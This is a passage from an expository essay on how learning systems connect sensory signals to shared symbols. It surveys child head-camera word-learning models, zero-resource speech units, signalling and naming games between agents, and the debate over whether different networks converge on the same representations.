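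Adults mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand, so the model tied both "hand" and "sand" to pictures of sand. The symbol was grounded in the sense that the model had connected it to signals through its own training, but they were the wrong signals. In a related failure, called a reasoning shortcut, a system gives correct answers even though its symbols stand for the wrong things.

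The study comes much closer than the ship classifiers to meeting Taddeo and Floridi's condition, because even its vision network learned without labels, from the same child's video. But people transcribed the speech, which gave the model separate written words instead of a stream of sound. The adults in the recordings also already used categories such as balls, cars and cribs, and their speech passed on some of these categories. Vong and colleagues estimate that a directly labelled example is worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

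### More children and more hours

One child's recordings might be unusual, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech-recognition software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children and trained separate models for each child. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%, where chance was again 25%, so the method works for more than one child. For the original child, however, about 3.5 times as much data raised the score on the earlier test only from 61.6% to 63.2%. In the videos of the child with the lowest score, the parents often talked to each other about things the camera did not show.

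Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a much more negative result in *EgoBabyVLM*, using 863 hours of video from BabyView, a larger collection of children's head-camera recordings. Their test includes rare words and grammatical constructions as well as common nouns, and chance is 50%. A contrastive model, the kind Vong and colleagues used, scored 53.6%, and a model that learned to generate captions scored 50.5%. When trained on a similar number of captioned photographs instead, the contrastive model scored 66.5%.

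To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave a growing share of the photographs the wrong captions. The score fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions wrong, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three quarters and 48.8% with all of them. They conclude that learning depends on how well language and images match. The experiment supports this, but it also shows that a model can learn despite a lot of mismatch, since with three quarters of the captions wrong it still did far better than the model trained on children's video. Either much less than a quarter of what people say around a child describes what the camera sees, or something else about the recordings also makes learning hard. For example, the utterances average five words, half the length of the captions.

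In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated learning to see from learning words. They used 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children. In each experiment, they froze the weights of a pretrained vision network and trained only the word vectors and a layer connecting them to the network. The test covered 60 common objects, with four pictures to choose from.

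The model scored 81.6% with the largest vision network, which had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. With vision networks trained on the children's videos, it scored above chance but far lower. The gap remained when the test pictures also came from children's videos, so the style of the photographs does not explain it. All the vision networks could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly. With the weaker networks, the model failed mainly at working out which thing in a cluttered scene a word referred to.

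Frank and colleagues also used Google's model Gemini to classify whether each utterance referred to something visible. It labelled about 10% of the pairs as doing so, though comparison with human judgements suggests the true share is nearer 16%. Training only on the pairs Gemini selected raised the score to 88.8%, while removing them from the full dataset reduced it sharply. A small part of what a child hears therefore carries most of the information about what nouns refer to.

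These scores are strong evidence that a learner can pick up common nouns by noticing which words and objects occur together, but weaker evidence that it can do so from its own sensing alone. The internet images had no labels, but people chose what to photograph, and other people or programs selected the images for the dataset. The 88.8% score depends on even more outside help, since Gemini could not have picked out the useful utterances without already connecting words with pictures.

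Children also seem to learn differently from the models. The models improve even with little data, but one-year-olds recognise few of the tested words, although they have had more hours of experience than the models' training data contain. During their second year, children improve much faster than the models. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention and the ability to infer what a speaker means may all be maturing at that time. The models also differ from children in going through the same recordings many times in random order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) presents a method that learns vision and words from scratch from the recordings, taken as a single stream in chronological order.

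### Finding the units of speech

All of these models started with written words, so someone or something had already divided the speech into symbols. By contrast, the Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2015, aims to build speech systems from raw audio, without text or expert labels such as phonemes (*Self-supervised language learning from raw audio*, 2022). A phoneme is a speech sound that a language uses to distinguish words, as English uses the vowels in "bag" and "beg".

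According to *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (2021), earlier editions asked for units the size of words or smaller, and the 2021 edition asked for a model of the language itself. The organisers' own system used a network trained without labels to turn short slices of sound into vectors. It then grouped the vectors by k-means, which places k centres among them, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group. Each slice's group number served as its symbol, and a language model learned to predict these numbers as if they were text.

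The resulting symbols correspond to real regularities in speech, but they are usually smaller than phonemes. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) reports that these symbols correspond more closely to phonemes than to the speaker's identity or gender, but that the same phoneme gets different symbols in different contexts. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023) also describes them as events smaller than a phoneme, and finds that vowels are spread over more symbols than consonants are.

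Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoPhon*, measured the match in twelve languages, six for developing systems and six for the final test. They started with networks trained on 6,000 to 8,000 hours of speech in other languages and gave them ten hours of each new one. In the easier task, the system sorts the sound into 256 units, and each unit then counts as the phoneme with which it most often coincides. One measure is the share

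I(p; u) / H(p),

where H(p) is the uncertainty about which phoneme a random slice of speech belongs to, and I(p; u) is the amount by which knowing the unit reduces that uncertainty. If the units determined the phonemes completely, the share would be 100%. The best system reached about 65% on the test languages.

Transcription is harder. The phone error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra sounds divided by the number of sounds in the correct transcription, so it can exceed 100%. A system that transcribes the three sounds of "bag" as b-p-a-e-a-g-k has inserted four extra sounds, an error rate of 133%. The best system averaged 61.7% on the test languages, with rates from 41% for Basque to 96% for Mandarin Chinese, and more than two thirds of its errors were insertions.

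In the stricter task, the system may use only as many units as the language has phonemes, plus one for silence, and each unit must stand for a different phoneme. Even the best system had an error rate of about 120%. Poli and colleagues attribute this to several units going to common sounds such as "a" and "i" while rare phonemes get few or none, which leaves some units standing for phonemes they fit badly.

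Lorello and Lippi's *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations* (2023) gives useful names to two missing properties. A set of symbols is non-ambiguous if different things never share a symbol, and pure if each thing has as few symbols as possible. A system can easily have one property without the other. As Poli and colleagues point out, if every slice of sound had its own unit, each unit would match exactly one phoneme. Such a system would be non-ambiguous, but it would need an unlimited number of symbols, so it would not tie signals to a finite set.

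Phonemes are not the only sensible way to divide speech, so a poor match with them does not prove that the units are bad. In the inventories that Poli and colleagues use, Thai has separate phonemes for "p" with and without a puff of air, while English has only one. A learner could discover from sound alone that the puff varies, but to know whether the difference matters, it would have to find out whether speakers use it to tell words apart. Even in the easier task, the units get their phoneme names from transcriptions supplied by people or their software.

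### Systems trained mainly on text

Large language models trained mainly on text have the opposite difficulty, because they start with a finite stock of tokens and no sensor signals, much like Harnad's dictionary learner. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether the vectors inside such models can refer to things in the world. They argue that some can, especially after training on human feedback, because causes and a history of selection can connect them to the world through the people who wrote the text and judged the answers. They consider a camera or a body neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) looks for the connection inside a model. It gives each word one token for descriptions of a scene and another for speech, so the model has to learn that the two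 belong together. Models do learn this, mainly through components in their middle layers that carry information from the scene to the predicted word. In the text-only version, however, the scene is itself made of tokens, so the experiment explains only how a model links symbols to each other, not to signals. Mollo and Millière may be right that text is enough for reference, but Harnad requires the link to run through the system's own senses.

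### Grounded but different

Two learners can each do everything Harnad asks and still disagree about what a symbol covers. Different surroundings are enough to cause this. Suppose one learner grows up among horses and cows and learns to recognise a horse by its lack of horns, while another grows up among horses and donkeys and relies on short ears. Each has grounded "horse" in its own senses and is right about every animal it has met, so neither has any reason to suspect that the other means something different. But when a mule arrives, the first learner calls it a horse and the second does not.

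Vong and Lake's three models could differ in the same way. They trained each one on recordings from a different child's life and tested it only on pictures from that child's video, so the scores cannot show whether "ball" covers the same things for all three.

Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, criticise Harnad's formulation for leaving this out. A word's meaning can change over time and differ between communities, so they think a robot has to learn its symbols from people as well as from its surroundings, and sometimes invent new ones with those people. Lorello and Lippi also say that agents exchanging symbols face the additional challenge of giving each symbol the same meaning. The two horse-watchers could settle the matter if one pointed at the mule and said "horse" and the other objected, much as agents in colour-naming experiments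 adjust their words after a misunderstanding.

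## The view that agents make a shared dictionary by adjusting to one another

Many researchers think that agents first come to share symbols by adjusting their words and categories to one another, much like the two horse-watchers could do to settle their disagreement.

According to Achille and Soatto, agents building a shared dictionary must be in the same surroundings and observe the same things at the same time, each through its own sensors. The encodings behind the shared symbols stay private, and Achille and Soatto think exchanging them would be pointless, since many different encodings can represent the same concept. Even under these conditions, agents that agree on finitely many observations may still disagree on the concept.

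Achille and Soatto conclude that most concepts cannot be communicated, because a finite dictionary can hold only finitely many. This is true of symbols used one at a time, but they leave aside combinations of symbols. For example, ten words for shapes and ten for colours can together describe a hundred kinds of object.

Their paper doesn't explain how agents settle on common symbols. Researchers in philosophy, robotics and machine learning have studied this with simple games.

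### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who cannot see the state, chooses a response. Both get a reward if the response suits the state. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) treats most later models as extensions of this game.

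Suppose a lookout sees either a tug or a tanker approaching a harbour and can raise flag A or flag B. A harbour master sees only the flag and prepares a berth for one type of ship. The table gives their average reward if tugs and tankers arrive equally often and a correct berth is worth 1.

| | Harbour master reads A as tug, B as tanker | Harbour master reads A as tanker, B as tug | Harbour master always prepares the same berth |
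|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout raises A for tugs, B for tankers | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Lookout raises B for tugs, A for tankers | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Lookout always raises the same flag | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If both use A for tugs, they always succeed. If only the lookout switched the flags, the reward would fall to 0, and if the lookout always raised the same flag, it would fall to ½. The harbour master has no reason to change either. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Using B for tugs is an equally good equilibrium, so the flags themselves don't determine what they mean. With ten states and ten signals, there are 3,628,800 equally good conventions.

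The bottom right corner is also an equilibrium, because there is no point in raising informative flags for someone who ignores them. But it is fragile, since neither player would lose anything by trying something else. The incentive to communicate also depends on how varied the world is. If nine ships in ten are tugs, a harbour master who always prepares the tug berth is right 90% of the time without looking at the flags.

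Lewis assumed that players are rational. As Zubek and colleagues recount, the philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that a convention can also emerge without rational players, if more successful strategies spread through a population. In his view, signals get their meaning when the population settles on one of the possible conventions.

However, the game leaves out much of the signal-to-symbol problem. Both players already sort ships into tugs and tankers, so they only have to agree on labels. Agents with sensors may each sort their signals differently.

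### Colour names

In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) simulated agents that had to form their own categories. The agents saw colours from a standard set of 1,269 samples called Munsell chips. They received each colour as three numbers, for lightness, red versus green, and yellow versus blue.

An agent's category consisted of one or more units, each centred on a particular colour m. A unit's response to a colour x was

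z(x) = exp(−½ · [(x1 − m1)² + (x2 − m2)² + (x3 − m3)²] / σ²)

with σ set to 10. A colour at a distance of 10 from the centre therefore produced a response of 0.61, and one at a distance of 30 only 0.01. The agent added up the weighted responses of each category's units and assigned the colour to the category with the highest total.

In the first experiment, ten agents learned without communicating. In each game, an agent saw four chips and had to find a category that fitted one of them, the topic, but none of the others. If it failed, it created a new category centred on the topic when its success rate was below 95%, and otherwise added a unit to an existing category. After 1,000 games, the agents succeeded almost every time, but with different categories. Steels and Belpaeme measured the differences with a score that is zero when all agents have identical categories. Five separate populations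 scored between 9.2 and 9.8.

In the second experiment, the agents played a guessing game in pairs. The speaker found a category for the topic chip and said the word it most strongly associated with that category, inventing one from random syllables if necessary. The hearer pointed to the chip that best fitted its own category for the word. If this was the wrong chip, the speaker pointed to the right one. Associations between words and categories began at a strength of 0.5. A successful game added 0.1 to the association used and subtracted 0.1 from its competitors, while a failed game subtracted 0.1 from the association used. Success also strengthened the colour category linked to the word, so communication affected the categories as well as the names.

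The agents came to understand each other in up to 90% of games, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference score within each population was now only 0.30 to 0.55. Part of this fall could be an artefact, because the score also falls when agents have more categories. A safer comparison is between populations that learned under the same rules, where the score ranged from 3.8 to 6.1. Each population had in effect settled on its own convention, since agents that had talked to each other had far more similar categories than agents that had learned the same way in another population.

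According to Steels and Belpaeme, agents that learned categories alone before learning words would fail, because their categories would already be too different. Once a population had a language, however, newcomers could learn it. When the simulation regularly replaced one agent with a beginner, communication stayed successful unless replacements came too quickly.

Steels and Belpaeme also tested two other ways agents might come to share categories. In the first, agents inherited their categories, with mutations, from the most successful members of the previous generation. The differences within a population nearly vanished, but adapting to new colours took about 20 generations, where individual learners had needed only about two dozen games. The second test was whether the colours of the real world would lead every agent to the same categories. Categories extracted from photographs of natural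 and urban scenes differed about half as much between agents as those extracted from evenly distributed colours. But they were hardly more like human categories, with correlations of 0.62 for natural scenes and 0.58 for urban ones, compared with 0.56 for random colours.

In *Language and the game of life*, one of the responses published with the study, Harnad (2005) objected that colours are an unrepresentative kind of category and that language is more than naming. He thinks language evolved because people could use it to teach each other new categories, instead of learning each one by trial and error. This objection fairly limits what the experiment shows about the origin of language, but the experiment still shows that feedback about words can bring private categories closer together.

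Jameson objected in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that the simulation omits much of the variation in how people perceive colour. This omission matters especially for the signal-to-symbol problem, because all the simulated agents received the same three numbers from a given chip. Steels and Belpaeme themselves point out that real robots have cameras that differ slightly. In another response, David Bimler noted that colour-blind people know that red and green are opposites even when the two look very similar to them. They presumably learned this from how others talk about colours, but the guessing game cannot convey such relations between categories.

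### Discrete signals from a continuous range

Steels and Belpaeme's agents exchanged words that were discrete from the start. Lieck, Wall and Rohrmeier removed this assumption in a 2021 simulation, described in *Discretisation and Continuity*. One agent had to convey a point in a continuous space of meanings by choosing a point in a continuous space of signals, such as a pitch. Random noise altered the signal slightly on the way. The other agent guessed the meaning, and both received a reward that was highest for an exact match and fell smoothly as the guess got further away. The agents adjusted their choices after each round of 10,000 signals.

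Lieck and colleagues define a symbol as a connected region of usable signals, separated from other symbols by a gap of unused signals. If pitch conveys brightness, no gap is needed, because a higher pitch can always mean a brighter light. The agents often found such a smooth code, but gaps appeared for three reasons.

Sometimes the agents settled on a bad convention, such as using rising pitch for most of the brightness range but putting the brightest lights at the bottom of the pitch range. This caused confusion where the two pieces met, but moving a single signal would have made things worse, so the agents were very unlikely to abandon the arrangement. Noisier transmission made them more likely to find the smooth code.

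Gaps also appeared when the meanings fell into two separate groups. The agents divided the signals into two regions, one for each group, and used variation within each region to convey finer differences in meaning. Lieck and colleagues compare this to speech, where words distinguish separate meanings and intonation adds detail.

The remaining cause was a mismatch in shape between signals and meanings. Suppose an agent conveys brightness by the direction of a clock hand. If just after twelve means darkest and just before twelve means brightest, a slight error can turn one into the other. The agents learned to avoid directions near twelve.

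These results show that discrete signals can emerge from a continuous range, but they do not yet show that a vocabulary can. The clock hand has only one symbol under Lieck and colleagues' definition, because a single gap in a circle leaves one connected region. Separate groups of meanings seem the most promising source of larger vocabularies, because each additional group could get its own region.

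### Agreement without feedback

In both simulations, the agents learned from being told how well they had done. In *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022), Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because children learn most words without explicit correction. Their agents rely instead on joint attention, in which both know they are looking at the same object, though from different viewpoints.

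Each agent turns what it sees into an internal representation, z, which is a list of numbers. The speaker then picks a name at random, favouring names that fit its own representation. The listener compares the proposed name with the one it currently uses and accepts the proposal with probability

r = min(1, P(z | proposed name) / P(z | current name)),

where z is the listener's representation and P(z | name) is how probable that representation would be if the name were right. After going through all the objects, the listener updates its categories, and the agents swap roles.

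Suppose the listener currently calls an object "bo" and the speaker proposes "ka". The listener's representation has a probability of 0.4 under "bo" and 0.2 under "ka", so r is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and the listener switches to "ka" half the time. If the listener currently called the object "ka" and the speaker proposed "bo", r would be 2, and the listener would always switch.

The speaker's preferences determine how often it proposes each name, so the listener doesn't need to know how sure the speaker is. Suppose the speaker favours "ka" by 9 to 1 and so proposes it 90% of the time. The listener favours "bo" by 2 to 1, so it accepts "ka" half the time and always accepts "bo". A listener using "bo" then switches to "ka" in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of rounds, while a listener using "ka" switches to "bo" in 10%. If neither agent changes its categories, the listener will in the long run use "ka" 4.5 times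 as often as "bo". Someone who could look inside both agents and combine their evidence would reach the same odds, since 9/1 × 1/2 = 4.5.

Taniguchi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The game is an instance of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a probability distribution by proposing changes and accepting only some. In the long run, the names and categories follow the distribution that a single system would infer from both agents' observations. In tests with handwritten digits and photographs of fruit, two agents formed categories and shared names about as well as that single system. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) and *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) apply the game to emotions.

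The game comes closer than any of the others to Achille and Soatto's conditions, since the agents make independent observations and never see each other's encodings. But the theorem covers only the objects that both have observed, and it doesn't give the number of rounds they need. Joint attention also solves much of the problem in advance, because these agents always know which object a name is for, unlike the model that tied "hand" to pictures of sand. The designers choose how many names there are.

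### Success without the expected concepts

The strongest evidence against relying on such games comes from *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), which repeats an experiment by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues. In the experiment, two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, see two pictures of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender is told which is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver, which sees the pictures in random order, must then pick the target. Both get a reward if it succeeds. The pictures covered 463 concepts and first passed through a network already trained to recognise objects, so the agents had information about concepts from the start.

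The agents learned the game almost perfectly. To see what they had learned, Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similarly each agent's network represented every pair of pictures. The two agents' similarity scores had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the scores from the original image data. For example, two pictures of avocados were very similar in the original data (0.82) but dissimilar in the sender's network (−0.27). The sender's network also represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as almost identical (0.94), though they had nothing obvious in common.

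Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random numbers. The agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lazaridou's team had designed a harder game in which the sender and receiver see different pictures of each thing, so that they have to communicate about beavers in general. Agents trained on this version succeeded with random numbers 87% of the time.

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two inputs and had not learned the concepts. As further evidence, they report that the sender nearly always changed its symbol when the other input in a random pair became the target. This adds little, because any successful sender has to do so for the receiver to tell which input is the target.

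Their conclusion that the agents captured no conceptual properties is also too strong. Agents trained on the harder game succeeded 83% of the time when sender and receiver saw different pictures, so the symbols must have carried some information that different pictures of a beaver share, even if only something such as colour or texture. The experiment does show that agents can agree with each other almost perfectly without agreeing with people, because a game rewards them only for telling its pictures apart, which they can do in many ways.

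### Changing the game

One response is to make the game harder. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) has the receiver find the target among 128 images. A single two-way distinction can separate two pictures, but singling out one of 128 takes at least seven. The paper notes that agents could still invent an arbitrary code for each image based on its pixels, so it also varies the rules and the visual network to find out what encourages symbols that describe what the pictures show.

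Most earlier studies used a fixed visual network, so communication could not change how the agents saw. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) examines how different kinds of visual processing affect the language agents develop, and how that language affects their vision.

Another approach is to pass the language from one generation of agents to the next. Zubek and colleagues describe a 2003 simulation by Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby and Henry Brighton in which new agents learned from only some of the previous generation's utterances and had to infer the names of the remaining objects. This is impossible if the names are unrelated, but easy if one part of each name stands for colour and another for shape. Over the generations, the languages became more systematic in this way, and Kirby and others later got similar results with people. Passing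 a language on therefore makes it less likely to consist of arbitrary codes for individual objects, though its parts could still stand for properties that people would not choose.

Zubek and colleagues think such improvements do not go far enough. In their view, the field is stuck because most models treat meaning as a table that maps signals to objects. They recommend studying agents that have bodies and use signals to influence what others do, so that a symbol has to be useful in many situations. Bouchacourt and Baroni's results support this recommendation, since the agents they studied needed symbols for only one task.

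### Adding words between people and machines

A person and a machine often start with the same words. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, warn that the same words can hide different concepts. In one of their examples, an image classifier had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. They argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values, and that they will have to keep adjusting to each other through interaction, as people do in conversation.

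Sometimes a machine has a concept that people have no word for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were uncommon in human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and did better on new positions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and four players are a small sample, but the result suggests that people can learn a machine's concept from examples alone, before anyone has named it.

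Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught language models new words. For each word, they added a vector and trained only that vector, using examples of text that showed the intended concept, such as flattery or short answers. People could then use the word in a request to get that kind of text. The researchers also asked the models to explain the new words, and tested each explanation by putting it in a request in place of the word. Some explanations contained words that a human reader would see as unrelated to the concept but that had much the same effect on the model as the new word. So a model may use a new word as its teachers intended and still connect it with other words in ways that no person would.

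These methods all begin with a trained system. Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024), in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, ask how designers could build in a response to a concept before they know how the learner will represent it. For instance, designers might want a robot to have an innate drive to pick up rubbish without knowing what sensors it will have.

In the simplified version, a network receives a long series of images, each standing for a letter in an English text. It must learn to detect the sequence f-n-o-r-d without labels showing which letter each image stands for. The designers do not know the "font" in advance, but they know how often each letter follows another in English. After "t", for example, the next letter is "h" about 14% of the time.

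For each image, the network estimates the probability of each of the 26 letters. Multiplying these estimates by the known frequencies with which letters follow one another gives a prediction for the next letter, which training compares with the network's estimate for the next image. If the network mistakes images of "t" for "q", the prediction after each one will be "u", where the text mostly has other letters, and the loss will be high. The correct assignment gives a low loss because the resulting series of letters looks like English.

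Given handwritten letters with scrambled pixels, the best network distinguished "fnord" from other sequences 99.88% of the time, where chance was 50%, and identified 82.1% of individual letters. An identical network trained with labels identified 82.3%. In a harder version, photographs of apples stood for "a", beds for "f" and buses for "n", and detection fell to 85.5%. When the designers supplied only the frequency of each letter, the network identified hardly more letters than chance, partly because some letters, such as "l" and "h", are almost equally common.

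This result shows that one of Achille and Soatto's conditions is too strict. The designers and the network had the order of letters in English in common, and this was enough to connect the network's signals with the designers' symbols. The designers and the network never observed the same image together, and neither gave the other feedback.

It is less clear how far the method extends. Training usually got stuck with a wrong assignment of letters, so Pickett and colleagues started it 64 times and kept the network with the lowest loss. They also set the detector's threshold using the known proportion of "fnord" sequences in the test. A similar table for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion entries. The letter frequencies and the text shown to the network both came from English Wikipedia, and Pickett and colleagues have not tested the method with frequencies and text from different sources.

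## The view that the world leads different learners to the same categories

Pickett and colleagues used the regularities of English to connect a network's signals with letters. Some researchers think the regularities of the world could similarly lead different learners to much the same categories. In their view, the world has a structure of its own, and any learner that predicts the world well will find that structure. Learners would then share these categories before they communicate, and would only have to agree on names for them.

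Wentworth and Lorell (2025) support this view in *Natural Latents* by pointing to how small children learn words. A child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to pick out one meaning from all the possible ways of sorting signals. Children must therefore have found most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word, and those candidates must largely match what adults mean. But children and adults have the same kind of eyes and brain, so their agreement does not show that the world alone is responsible. Neural networks with different designs and training data provide a better test.

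### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that different neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality that casts them.

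A network represents each input as a vector. Vectors from two networks are not directly comparable, because each network has its own axes and often its own number of dimensions. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs the networks treat as similar. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision network, and did the same for its caption in a language model. The score for pair i is

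s(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / 10,

where A(i) is the set of neighbours according to the vision network and B(i) the set according to the language model. If three of the ten pictures closest to a picture of a tug also have captions among the ten closest to its caption, that pair scores 0.3. The average over all pairs would be 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for random neighbours.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks. The networks that did well on more tasks were more alike, while the weaker ones differed in many ways. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with the vision networks. The highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

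Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks at once than for a single task. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and they think this tendency grows with network size.

They also prove a result for an idealised world of discrete events, in which every sense records each event in its own way and never gives two events the same recording. The learner has to distinguish observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of its vectors for a and b approaches, up to a constant,

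K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur within the same short period. Suppose tugs and tankers each appear in 10% of periods. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1%. If they actually do so in 5%, K is log 5, or about 1.6. A learner with a camera and a learner with a hydrophone would both arrive at 1.6, because changing the recordings does not change how often the ships appear together.

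The proof requires a one-to-one match between recordings and events, which pictures and captions do not have. "A tug in a harbour" describes countless pictures, and no picture corresponds to "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is Huh and colleagues' own example. They expect representations to agree only as far as the inputs contain the same information, and they found that more detailed captions raised the scores.

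*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) has a related theorem about networks that learn from pairs of views of the same thing. According to the paper, two such networks with different senses learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their pairs connect the same states of the world. If each pair instead consists of an observation and a distorted copy of it, the representation is specific to each network's sense. So convergence depends partly on how the designers choose the pairs.

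### Translation without paired examples

If two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, a program should be able to match the arrangements without knowing which vectors represent the same input. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this for networks that turn passages of text into vectors, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Their program, vec2vec, received a million vectors from one network and a million from another, all for different passages. It learned to convert both kinds into a common form and back.

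Without matching pairs, the training relied on indirect tests. As a group, the translated vectors had to resemble real vectors from the target network. A vector translated to the target network and back had to return to its starting point, and translation had to preserve the distances between vectors. Jha and colleagues then translated the vectors of new texts and counted how often the nearest vector in the target network belonged to the same text. The table gives the range for pairs of networks with different underlying designs.

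| Test material | Texts to choose from | Correct match |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

The first row is strong evidence that these networks arrange ordinary text in much the same way. It is weaker evidence about the world, because all of them learned from text in which people had already sorted the world into words. The results with CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, were much less reliable. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. The program found the right match 1% of the time with 10,000 vectors from one of the networks, compared with 81% with 50,000. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task.

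In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) attempted the harder task of matching pictures to words. They looked for the pairing that makes the similarities among the pictures agree best with those among the words. This often worked, and they used it to build a picture classifier that needs no labelled pictures. However, they also searched for sets of categories that were likely to match well. The method also cannot distinguish two categories that have the same relations to all the others, because swapping them gives an equally good solution.

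### What the similarity scores measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity. Vectors with more dimensions can look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

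To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and recalculated the score each time. They took the value τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed and rescaled the real score s as

s(calibrated) = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

For example, if s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, the calibrated score is only 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once. It reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's pupil.

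Similar designs may also explain some of the agreement. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA similarity score of 0.864 with each other, and training lowered it to 0.612.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement about neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may include anything with wheels, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision network can find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same model of car. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Pairs of networks with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in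 the large collections. The score for pictures and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of the total.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Another of their experiments supports this only in part. They correlated the distances between pictures with the distances between long captions, and divided the result by the correlation between two vision networks. The ratio was 51% to 58% over all pictures but 77% to 85% within single categories, so by this measure the networks agree more within categories than overall.

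They also report that recent language models no longer follow the original trend, in which better models agreed more with vision networks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes this partly to poor captions. With careful, detailed captions, agreement correlated at 0.66 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Agreement between pictures and text rose above 0.3, while two networks with the same kind of input reached about 0.5. But these comparisons again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they do not address the objection about larger collections.

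*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges criteria for agreement in a lattice, with the strictest at the top. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis requires agreement by the top criterion, whereas shared neighbours are a criterion near the bottom.

### Similar geometry and identical boundaries

Two learners could arrange colours identically and still not have the same symbols. Huh and colleagues found that colours have roughly the same arrangement whether it is derived from how often they occur together in photographs, from text or from human judgements of similarity. Suppose two learners have exactly the same arrangement and place the colours between pure green and pure blue on a scale from 0 to 100. One says "blue" from 45 upwards and the other from 55. Any measure that compares the distances between colours gives them a perfect score, but they disagree about every colour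 from 45 up to 55.

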